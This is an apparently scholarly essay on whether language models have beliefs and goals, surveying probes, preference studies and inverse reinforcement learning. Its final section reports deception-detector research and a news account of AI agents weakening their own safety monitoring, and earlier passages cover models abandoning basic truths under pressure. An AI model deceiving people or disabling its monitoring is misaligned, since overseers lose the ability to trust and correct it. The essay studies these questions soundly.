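The computer scientist Murray Shanahan once wrote that a bare language model "does not really know anything" because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says that many readers misread him as claiming that AI systems can't have beliefs. He prefers to ask when it is appropriate to use a word, following Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. When he said that language models don't literally have beliefs, he meant that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for them in situations where it would be appropriate for a person.

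Shanahan thinks the word "belief" fits some systems better than others. A bare model only calculates probabilities, and he finds it misleading to say that something so passive has beliefs. A chatbot is less passive, so we can say loosely that it "thinks" we wrote a certain paper, but it can't go and look if we ask whether the pot over there is full of water. For Shanahan, "belief" fits best when someone finds something out and then acts differently. The word becomes more appropriate as we add the ability to see pictures, open web pages, run programs or control a robot. Many assistants can now do several of these things, so by his standard we can be less cautious about attributing beliefs to them than to the first chatbots.

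Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two arguments that language models have no minds. The first is that a model's apparent abilities break down when the task changes slightly. The second is that we can explain a model's behaviour by its training, without mentioning beliefs. They find neither argument decisive. A failure on one task may show only that the model lacks a particular ability, and an account of how a model came to behave as it does may be compatible with its having beliefs. They think we can cautiously attribute beliefs and desires to language models, as long as we don't take these to require consciousness.

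Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, Cappelen and Dever begin with the observation that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, rather than with a theory of belief. They argue that answering a question requires knowledge and knowledge requires belief, so ChatGPT has beliefs. But someone who doubts that ChatGPT has beliefs will probably also doubt that it *answers* questions in the sense that requires knowledge, and may say that it only produces text we can use as an answer. Cappelen and Dever reject this reply as an unmotivated way of explaining away what we can all see.

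### Quasi-beliefs

A programmer who wants to know which commands a model will use may only need to know whether it takes the code to be for Linux or for Windows. To let us describe models this way without first settling the nature of belief, Chalmers introduces the term "quasi-belief" in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. A system has the quasi-belief that p if we can interpret it, from its behaviour, as believing that p, according to an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Interpretationists define belief this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for the new term. We can then say that a model quasi-believes it is writing for Linux and leave open whether it really believes it.

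As Congdon notes, Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". A robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the flat.

The term "quasi-belief" doesn't help with indeterminacy, because its definition depends on how we can interpret the system. Suppose an AI agent chooses among tickets exactly as Ahmed did, so that many different probabilities for rain fit its choices equally well. If a single appropriate interpretation is enough for a quasi-belief, the agent quasi-believes that rain is more likely than dry weather and also that it is less likely. If every appropriate interpretation has to agree, it has neither quasi-belief. Chalmers could say that only one of the interpretations is appropriate, but then he would have to explain why, as Lewis tried to do with his constraints on interpreting Karl.

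So the new term lets us avoid asking whether a model really believes anything, but we still need a way to decide between two accounts of what it believes.

Congdon objects that quasi-beliefs are too unstable to be very useful, since a prompt that tells the model to play a villain reverses them at once. Chalmers replies that a core of consistency is enough, and that we can say a model lacks quasi-beliefs if its behaviour is too inconsistent. We might also question whether the villain's quasi-beliefs belong to the model at all.

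### Who would have the belief?

Learning more about language models could settle some of these disagreements. We can investigate, for example, how far a model's answers agree with one another, or whether its internal states differ when it writes about the two kinds of bat. Other disagreements are much older. Philosophers were already arguing about whether predictable behaviour is enough for belief when Block imagined his machine, and about whether selection can determine what a state means when they discussed frogs. The question of *who* has a belief rarely comes up with people, since each person has one body, but it does with language models because thousands of people can talk to the same model at once.

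Suppose a museum closes after a model's training has finished. One user tells the model about it, and another, in a separate conversation, convincingly says that the museum is still open. Whether the model believes that the museum has closed depends on what we count as the believer:

| The believer is | Does it believe that the museum has closed? |
| --- | --- |
| The model itself, defined by its weights | No, because neither conversation changes the weights |
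| The computer hardware | There is no clear answer, because the same chips may run both conversations |
| The model as it runs in one conversation | Yes in the first conversation, no in the second |
| The assistant character, wherever it appears | It believes both that the museum has closed and that it hasn't |

Beckmann and Butlin call the third candidate a virtual instance. They don't think the contradiction in the last row rules out the fourth candidate, because a single mind could have branches that learn different things, just as a person can believe different things at different times.

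Chalmers identifies the believer with a thread, a series of instances that successively take over the same conversation, even if they run different models. Beckmann and Butlin disagree with him about cases where the model changes. The new model gets the text of the conversation but has to build up its own internal states from it. Suppose the change comes after Claude has written "His hunger" and is planning to end the line with "rabbit". The new model might end it with "habit" instead. If the thread is the believer, it has dropped its plan for no reason. But the second believer never had that plan if each model's part of the conversation has its own believer.

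We could also divide a single conversation by character, or persona. Chalmers has heard from hundreds of people who say that a new AI entity, which he calls Aura, emerged from their long conversations with a language model, and many of them are convinced that it is conscious. In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin gave the model Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had come to behave like Aura. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times they asked who it was. When they shifted its stored internal activity from earlier in the conversation towards the normal assistant persona, it called itself a "language model" all ten times.

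Suppose the assistant says at the start of a conversation that it isn't conscious, and by the end a persona called Aura says that it is. If there is one believer per conversation, that believer has changed its mind, but if each persona is a separate believer, the two disagree and neither has changed its mind.

We don't divide Geraldine into two people just because her view of Adam changes with her mood. One could likewise decline to divide the model, since Aura can still draw on everything that happened earlier in the conversation. Interpretationists have a reason to divide it, though, because the assistant and Aura are each easier to predict than the two together. The best division may also depend on what they want to predict, and Beckmann and Butlin accept that there may be no single right answer. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) doubts that the ordinary idea of an AI includes patterns of internal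 activity like those Beckmann and Butlin use to identify personas.

Counting the same persona in different conversations as one believer makes sense only if personas are clearly distinct. Beckmann and Butlin think there is partial evidence that models tend to settle into a few stable personas, including the assistant. But if one persona shades into another, there may be no fact about how many believers there are. If developers trained away every persona except the assistant, there would be just one believer per model.

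## How well do attributed beliefs predict what language models do?

Suppose a language model puts the chance that a patient has kidney disease at 40%. If it believes this, we should be able to predict its other answers, such as whether it will recommend a test and which bets on the diagnosis it will advise us to accept. If its answers are unrelated to one another, we gain nothing by saying it has a belief about the patient.

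Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model read a description of a patient who might have chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players argue about which of them are secretly werewolves, and judged one of the players. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two groups would have the higher average result.

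Smolin and Wilder asked the model sixteen questions about every case. Three were about how likely something was, and the model had to answer with a number, a range, or a phrase such as "very unlikely". For the other thirteen, it had to make a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. They then tried to account for all sixteen answers with a single number between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief.

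To test the number, they calculated it from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For example, they used the three likelihood answers about a new patient to predict the thirteen decisions. For the most capable models, the predictions correctly ordered two cases that the model had answered differently about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

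One number per case also seems to be enough, since predictions hardly improved when Smolin and Wilder allowed two per case. If the decisions had drawn on information that the number left out, we would expect models to say yes to screening more often for patients who were ill than for healthy patients with the same number. The capable models showed very little of this difference. Simply asking the best models for a probability works well, since the probability they stated was over 90% as useful for prediction as all their other answers together.

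### Three ways to ask for the same decision

Twelve of the thirteen decisions came in matched sets of three. One set for a patient looked like this:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient is twice as costly as screening a healthy one.

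Let *p* be the probability of disease. The bet gains 2*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than zero if *p* is above 1/3. The average loss is 2*p* without screening and 1 − *p* with it, so screening is also better if *p* is above 1/3. Anyone who acts on a definite degree of belief and neither seeks nor avoids risk will therefore give the same answer to all three.

The strongest models came close to doing so. Weaker models often accepted a bet only at a higher probability. They may still have had beliefs, since people who dislike gambling do the same. A model that says 60% and declines the bet may accept bets only at 70% or above.

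For the strongest models, Smolin and Wilder could also predict answers to one of these ways of asking from answers to the other two, and answers in one subject area from answers in the other two. This success would be hard to explain if the models had only learned a separate way of responding to each kind of question.

### What the number leaves open

A single number can encode any behaviour if we don't restrict how it connects to action. We could write 1 for every yes and 0 for every no, put the digits after a decimal point, and call the result the model's "belief". This number would account perfectly for thirteen random answers. Even an orderly pattern needn't involve belief. A model might screen only patients with a moderate chance of disease, and we could learn to predict its choices without learning anything about what it believed. Wilder also says that predictability alone isn't enough.

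Smolin and Wilder therefore required that a higher degree of belief always make a yes more likely. For each decision, they used this formula:

log odds of a yes = α + β × log odds of the belief, with β greater than 0.

The odds of a belief are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a belief of 0.5 has odds of 1. The numbers α and β may differ between decisions but not between patients.

Like Lewis's constraints on interpreting Karl, this restriction rules out many strange interpretations before we look at the evidence, but not all of them. Suppose we multiply the odds of every belief by 4, so that 0.5 becomes 0.8 and 1/3 becomes 2/3. If we also lower every α by β × log 4, the formula predicts exactly the same decisions. We faced the same kind of choice between interpretations with Ahmed's tickets.

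Smolin and Wilder settle the matter by taking the models' stated probabilities at face value, on average. A stubborn interpreter could reply that when a model says "33%" about a disease, it means 67%. But the model would presumably also say "33%" about a patient's being healthy if it said "67%" about disease, and there "33%" would have to mean about 11%. An interpretation that gives "33%" two meanings predicts just as well, but we have good reason to reject it because it is less simple. So the experiment is strong evidence that belief is a real pattern in these models' behaviour, in Dennett's sense, but it doesn't refute someone who thinks, as Quine did, that simplicity in translation is only a convenience.

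### Can we talk a model out of a belief?

The inferred belief also depends on the reasoning the model writes before it answers. With two of the models, Smolin and Wilder sampled five lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability five times after each. Differences between the lines of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. For some purposes, we may therefore need to say what a model believes in a particular conversation rather than in general.

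A conversation can also change what a model says about much more basic matters. Quine compared a person's beliefs to a web. We can easily give up one near the edge, such as that a friend lives in Germany, but giving up a central one, such as 2 + 2 = 4, would force us to change many others. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for central beliefs in eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026.

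The researchers chose five claims: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true, and that 2 + 2 = 4. Each model had five fresh conversations about each claim. In each conversation, the model first defended the claim. The researchers then pressured it over several turns, for example by appealing to friendship or by arguing that a system trained on text can't really know anything, but they offered no evidence against the claim. A model failed if it asserted the opposite or openly suspended judgement.

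All the models gave in to some form of persuasion. The older ones gave in to appeals to friendship and trust. Some of the newer ones resisted these but gave in after admitting that they couldn't prove their own reasoning reliable. They could have said that they couldn't answer the argument but still knew that 2 + 2 = 4, as most of us would if a clever sceptic challenged us.

Sokol and colleagues conclude only that these models didn't protect these claims as we would expect them to protect core beliefs. One failure in five conversations was enough to count, so we can't tell from the results how often models give way. The researchers didn't put people through the same conversations or measure anything inside the models. They acknowledge that a model may only have been going along with the user.

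This last possibility makes it hard to say what the models believed. Sydney might agree that there is no beer in the fridge, just to end an argument, and then go to the fridge to get one. Similarly, if a model has just agreed that the Earth is flat, we would like to know what shape it assumes when asked to plan a flight from Australia to Chile. Smolin and Wilder's method could help, because it compares what a model says with many decisions that ought to depend on what it says. Another approach is to look inside the model.

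### Probes

A model processes a sentence in stages called layers, each of which produces a list of thousands of numbers. A probe, such as the one that recovered the Othello board, takes only these numbers as input. Researchers also use probes to tell whether a sentence is true. The simplest probes multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results, and a high total counts as "true". Researchers find the weights by training the probe on labelled sentences. The weights define a direction in the space of possible lists, often called a truth direction.

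Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking inside because they doubt that we can find stable beliefs in a language model from behaviour alone. We can offer it a bet, for example, but we can't pay it. Smolin and Wilder's results make this doubt less pressing, since capable models answer questions about imaginary bets quite consistently. Still, Herrmann and Levinstein give a useful account of what an internal state would have to be like to count as a belief. They propose four conditions, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

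1. *Accuracy.* The state marks mostly true sentences as true, at least on subjects where we would expect the model to know.
2. *Coherence.* If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
3. *Uniformity.* It works the same way for sentences about cities, numbers and plants.
4. *Use.* The model relies on it in deciding what to write. If we alter the activity so that "Umbrellas keep people dry" counts as false, the model should stop recommending umbrellas.

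A probe can be accurate on some sentences without detecting truth. One early probe was right over 80% of the time about simple facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not". A probe may also have learned to detect what people commonly believe, because researchers can only label sentences whose truth is well established, and most people believe those. Testing for coherence doesn't rule out every alternative either, because the sentences that would be true in some other possible world are also consistent with one another. The frog's visual state raised the same difficulty.

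Newer work explains the trouble with negation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on one Llama model with 32 layers, using sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on sentences of this kind, but until about the tenth layer they got almost every negated sentence wrong. In the middle layers they handled both. The early layers seem to reflect the wording, and something closer to truth appears later. For sentences that required arithmetic or counting, it appeared later still, and probes trained on simple facts often failed on harder tasks.

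For simple statements, a single truth direction can be stable. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a probe that researchers trained once on Qwen3-32B and then applied to fifteen versions of the model that had received different further training. The probe scored a true statement above a false one 94 to 100% of the time, depending on the version. Negating a claim also moved its score in the right direction in all twelve cases the researchers could test. So the evidence for uniformity is fairly good for simple facts but poor for anything the model has to work out.

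The fourth condition, use, raises another problem. Researchers can test it by steering, which means pushing a model's activity along a direction and watching how its answers change, but the direction that best detects a concept may not be the best one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models and found that the two directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

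The probe may still have found something the model uses. Suppose a model's activity consists of only two numbers, *a* and *b*. True sentences raise *a* by 1 and leave *b* alone, while irrelevant features of a sentence, such as its length, raise or lower both by the same amount. The best detector is *a* − *b*, because subtracting *b* cancels the irrelevant part. But to make the model treat a sentence as true, we should raise *a* and leave *b* alone. In this example, a single internal difference between true and false sentences explains both results, although detecting it and changing it require different directions.

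### A change of mind or a change of role?

With a good probe, we could check whether a model that says something false also internally represents it as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They measured how the models represented false claims that the figure would have accepted, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. Instructing a model to play Darwin changed what it said but had little effect on the probe's score. Training it on answers in Darwin's voice raised the score by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false sentence scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. When challenged, these models stood by the false claims only 14% of the time.

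Sturgeon and colleagues also tested a model that training had made broadly malicious. Its probe scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and it stood by the false claims in the test 56% of the time. The probe and the behaviour agree for both models, which is a good reason to think that the first was mostly acting and the second had changed more thoroughly.

Conversation can also change what a probe finds. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed a conversation in which an AI system comes to claim that it is conscious. Between the start and end of the conversation, the answer that the model they studied represented as factual to the question of whether it has conscious experiences changed from "no" to "yes". Its representations of general facts, such as whether sound can travel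 through empty space, hardly changed. A story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

This could mean that the model had changed its mind about itself, or that the direction had come to stand for something else, such as what the model's character would say. Davidson's turquoise vase raises the same problem. The direction still separated true from false answers to general questions about sound, so it probably hadn't changed its meaning altogether. But it could still mean "true" for physics and "in character" for consciousness, and Lampinen and colleagues warn against assuming that a direction keeps a fixed meaning. Their warning would also apply if we probed a model at the moment it gave up the claim that the Earth is round.

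A direction might also stand for something weaker than belief. Friedman and Duede (2026) point out in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that people often accept a claim for some purpose without believing it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she plans his defence, reason consistently from that claim and act on it in court. Such a state could largely meet all four conditions. To find out whether she believes he is innocent, we have to see what she does outside the case, such as whether she would let him look after her children.

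Friedman and Duede conclude that we can't understand a model's internal states without studying its behaviour in many situations. They are right that a probe reading in a single setting can't distinguish belief from acceptance. But we can use probes in many settings too, as the role-playing and conversation studies did. If a model represented the Earth as flat only while talking to one insistent user, that would suggest acceptance, whether we learned it from a probe or from the model's answers.

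Another argument, from Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) in *Are Language Models Rational?*, is that some models can't have beliefs, whatever a probe finds. A false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't. If a model has only learned to predict text, its internal states aren't defective as long as they help it predict, even if they are false. They may therefore represent the world without being beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think that later training can change this if it rewards truthful answers, so their doubt mainly concerns models without such training. Similar reasoning would also seem to apply to humans, since natural selection favoured brains that helped our ancestors reproduce. Yet we don't usually conclude that human beliefs are free of defects whenever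 they serve that purpose.

### Keeping a log

Chalmers proposes a more ambitious goal, thought logging, in which a second system would monitor an AI system and list its attitudes as they change. In his example, the log records that a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, therefore aims to make that move, and then makes it. The log couldn't include every attitude, since anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or pigs can fly, along with endless similar claims. It might list only the judgements active at the time. Like his quasi-beliefs, the states in the log needn't require a mind.

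No existing method comes close to this. A standard probe can detect only the propositions it was trained to find. Other methods can discover unexpected concepts in a model's activity, but if "kill" and "humans" are both active, we still don't know whether the model is representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Many models write out their reasoning in sentences before they answer, but this reasoning often omits or misstates what led to the answer. Researchers have also edited a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advises visitors to fly there, but when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't name the Eiffel Tower. It isn't obvious what a log should record about such a model.

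A log would also need rules for deciding which internal states have which contents. Chalmers admits that we have no complete theory of this, and that theories based on how a system uses its states often leave the contents indeterminate. If nothing inside the AI agent with Ahmed's tickets favoured one probability of rain over others, the log could list a single probability only by convention.

Goals are even harder to probe for than beliefs. Researchers train a probe for truth on sentences they already know to be true or false. They would need models whose goals they already knew to train a probe for goals in the same way.

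## Can an AI system's goals be read off from what it does?

Researchers have no stock of models with known goals to train probes on, so they usually try to infer a system's goals from its behavior.

One way to infer an AI system's goals from its behavior is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a number called a reward after each action and learns to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function gives the reward for every action in every situation, and a policy gives the action an agent takes in every situation. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

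Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because then no policy is better than any other. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions "just silly". Ng and Russell excluded them by looking for a reward function under which the observed policy does much better than its rivals. This is a sensible requirement, but we have to add it ourselves because watching the agent doesn't supply it.

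Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, just as switching from pounds to kilos doesn't change which box is heaviest. We can remove other ambiguities by watching the agent in more situations. If a robot always goes to the kitchen, it may be after the fridge or the window, and we can find out by moving the fridge. But this works only if the robot is good at getting what it wants.

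### A maximiser, a minimiser and a habit

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what we can infer about an agent's preferences without assuming that the agent is rational. They were interested in human preferences, but their argument applies to any agent. They explain a policy by combining a reward function with a *planner*, a rule that turns rewards into actions. The planner includes all the agent's rationality and biases.

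Suppose an AI agent can either keep or delete the log of its work when it finishes a job, and it always keeps it. At least three combinations explain this:

| Planner | Reward for keeping the log | Reward for deleting it | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Keeps it |
| Choose the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Keeps it |
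| Keep the log, whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Keeps it |

The same trick works for an agent that faces millions of situations. If we assign a reward of 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to everything else, it counts as a perfect maximiser. If we reverse the signs, it counts as a perfect minimiser. If we set all the rewards to zero and write the whole policy into the planner, it has habits but no goal. We can give the agent any reward function, provided we choose a planner to match. Watching it for longer won't show which account is right, because all three predict the same behaviour in every situation.

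Preferring the simplest account does little to help us choose among the three in the table, if we measure simplicity as Armstrong and Mindermann do, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account. We can compute the policy from any account that explains it, by applying the planner to the rewards, so no account can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each account in the table consists of that description and a few extra instructions, so all three are about as simple as an account can be.

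A sensible account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for various goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that treats this as a bias has to include the size of the effect for each good. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the silly accounts are among the simplest, as long as the programming language isn't contrived. They support the claim that the sensible account is more complicated well, but it is still only a conjecture.

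Even if the sensible account were short, simplicity couldn't distinguish it from its opposite, because we can turn any account into one with the opposite goals by adding two minus signs, one in front of the rewards and one in front of the planner.

### Which assumptions remove the ambiguity?

Many researchers assume that an agent is noisily rational, which means that it usually chooses the better action and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. In the standard version, the probability of an action is proportional to e^r, where r is the action's value. If our agent keeps the log 88% of the time, the ratio of the two probabilities is 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3. Since e² is about 7.4, keeping the log must be worth about 2 more than deleting it. Under this assumption, the 88% rate rules out an agent with no goal, which would keep the log half the time, and an agent that wanted the log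 gone, which would usually delete it.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* assumes noisy rationality to deal with an ambiguity that remains even if we know an agent's optimal behaviour exactly. But this assumption gives the wrong answer when mistakes are systematic. For example, if a chess program loses its queen to the same trap in every game, we would have to conclude that it wants to lose its queen.

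Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they include a view of what counts as roughly rational. They compare inferring reward from behaviour with inferring "ought" from "is", which David Hume thought impossible without a further premise. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that nobody could have learned them from observation alone.

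We can still test some of our assumptions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the axioms of rational choice as restrictions that researchers impose on a model's choices and then check. For example, if a model chooses option A over option B when A is listed first, we can swap their order. If it then chooses B, it was only choosing whichever option came first. We discover this pattern by testing, but calling it a bias, rather than a desire for whichever outcome comes first, is a stipulation, though hardly an arbitrary one.

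The minimiser in our table may differ from the maximiser only in notation, as Celsius differs from Fahrenheit. One rule converts its rewards into the maximiser's, and another converts its planner. If "wanting" something means, among other things, tending to bring it about, both accounts describe an agent that wants to keep the log. Lewis would have called that connection a platitude. We know it from the meaning of "want" rather than from studying the agent.

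An agent with a fixed habit differs from one that compares the likely results of keeping and deleting the log before it acts, and we might be able to tell which one we have by looking inside. If we could find the part that stores how much each result is worth, we could change those values and see whether the agent started deleting logs. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only what we can infer from the policy.

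### Measuring goal-directedness

Others have tried to measure how far a system pursues goals at all. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed comparing two explanations of a system's behaviour, one treating it as an agent with a goal and the other as a device that merely responds to inputs. In 2022 Zachary Kenton and colleagues suggested that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues based a measure on Dennett's intentional stance, which scores a system by how well we can predict its actions by supposing that it pursues a given goal as well as possible. A mouse that wanders at random through a maze scores lowest for wanting the cheese, and one that always takes the single best turn scores highest.

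Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that the score depends on how we describe the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour. They also point out that the calculation becomes intractable when two mice compete for the cheese and each has to guess what the other will do. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, because it reflects only how well a formal model fits a system.

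This conclusion is too strong. How well a given model fits the mouse is a fact about the mouse, even if we chose the model. We can also replace the cheese with bread and see whether the mouse still comes. The argument does show that we can't measure a system's goals without first deciding which goals to consider, and that there may be no right level of detail.

More recent work tries to separate what a system wants from what it can do. In 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues estimated a model's abilities and then measured how far it used them for a given task. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with probes. They asked GPT-OSS-20B to find its way to a goal square through grids with walls. The model did worse on larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or reflecting a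 grid made no significant difference, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to how the grid was drawn.

They then put a key in the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key 67% of the time.

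We could say that the model wanted the key, that it wrongly believed it would need the key, or that its training had given it a habit of collecting keys. Each would explain the detours. We met the same problem with Ahmed's tickets, where a change in his beliefs could offset a change in his desires. With the model, though, we can run more tests. If we tell it that no grid contains a door and it stops collecting keys, a false belief is the best explanation.

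The probes recovered a rough map from the model's internal activity, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. This helps to distinguish a model that isn't trying to reach the goal from one that has the goal's location wrong. But the researchers had told the model its goal, and it would be much harder to find a goal that nobody had given it.

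### Do language models have coherent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for such goals in 23 language models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly made each model choose between two of them by answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and combined the answers.

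They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and fitted these numbers to the model's choices with this formula:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)).

Φ is a standard function that turns any number into a probability. The probability is 0.5 if the averages are equal, and about 0.76 if x's average is 1 higher and both spreads are 1.

The formula predicted choices more accurately for larger models. A model has a preference cycle if it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Tossing coins would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Developers wouldn't want some of these preferences. For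 example, GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o using two answer scales. On a four-point scale, which forced the model to favour one country, it ranked some countries above others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose "No preference" for every pair of the eleven countries. The researchers also gave five models survey questions about values. Reversing the order of the answers often changed the results by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

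Their result for GPT-4o doesn't show that its forced choices were random, since random choices wouldn't produce a consistent ranking. Something about the countries' names was affecting the model's choices, but we can't call it a preference for saving some people over others just because the choices were consistent. A shopper who doesn't care which of two identical tins she buys may still always take the one on the left. We also can't take "No preference" at face value, because developers have good reason to train a model to say that all lives are equal.

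Other models also avoid choosing when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when 24 models were asked about their preferences and allowed to answer "equal preference" or "depends", they gave one of those answers between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

A model that makes inconsistent choices may still have preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model may switch between several rankings, each of which is coherent. Suppose it ranks three outcomes x > y > z, y > z > x, and z > x > y, each a third of the time. Then it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, each two-thirds of the time. Its average preferences are circular, although its preferences on any single occasion are not.

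We expect a desire to affect more than answers to questions about preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. The preference rankings they obtained predicted 94% of further choices. They then asked each model to write essays, translations and other texts for a competition, and said that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges who didn't know which outcome each text was written for preferred those written for high-ranked outcomes 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

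The judges could detect extra effort, since they preferred the text written under a direct instruction to do well 77% of the time. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they didn't ignore the stated consequences altogether, since they wrote worse texts when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful than when there was no sponsor. The rankings are a real pattern, but in these tests the pattern didn't extend to effort. Zhou and Ackerman mention another study in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations.

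Choices in games may be a better guide. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had models play three games in which a player's own payoff can conflict with other players' payoffs, equality or the environment. They estimated how much weight a model gave to each of these, together with how far it planned ahead, how often it repeated its last move and how often it chose at random. Preferences measured with standard questionnaires and choice tasks didn't reliably predict how the models played, but estimates from one game helped predict play in the others.

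Evidence of this kind supports a list of possible planners that would otherwise be only a convenient guess. It still can't rule out an account with all the signs reversed, because that account makes the same predictions in every game.

### Did the model mean to deceive?

Uncertainty about goals is especially a problem for research on deception, because a model that says something false may simply be wrong. To deceive us, it has to be trying to give us a false belief in order to achieve something. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that testing a detector requires examples we already know to be deceptive or honest, and argue that we don't have enough of them.

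We know roughly what animals want, such as food and safety, so we can work out what they believe from what they do. We are often unsure about both the beliefs and the goals of a language model, and Smith and colleagues call the resulting attributions "very underdetermined". They add that even for people there may be no fact about the exact content of a belief. If I say that I left my keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether I believe it is in the bedroom or just on some flat surface.

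A dog that wants to go out and play may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining in the same way when its owner is obviously sceptical, the second, simpler explanation seems better. We can test models similarly by changing what we tell them about their audience.

But changing what we tell a model may also change what it thinks it is doing. In one test, the model plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. In another test, a user asked a question about viruses, said that the right answer would help to make a biological weapon, and demanded a one-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong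 letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to deceive the user. And when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was so hard to persuade otherwise that they thought it might really have believed it.

They think we can learn more from agents that act as well as talk, because an action can contradict what an agent says. But actions can be ambiguous too. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its safety monitoring. OpenAI thought this behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but couldn't satisfactorily explain it.

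### When do we need to know the goal?

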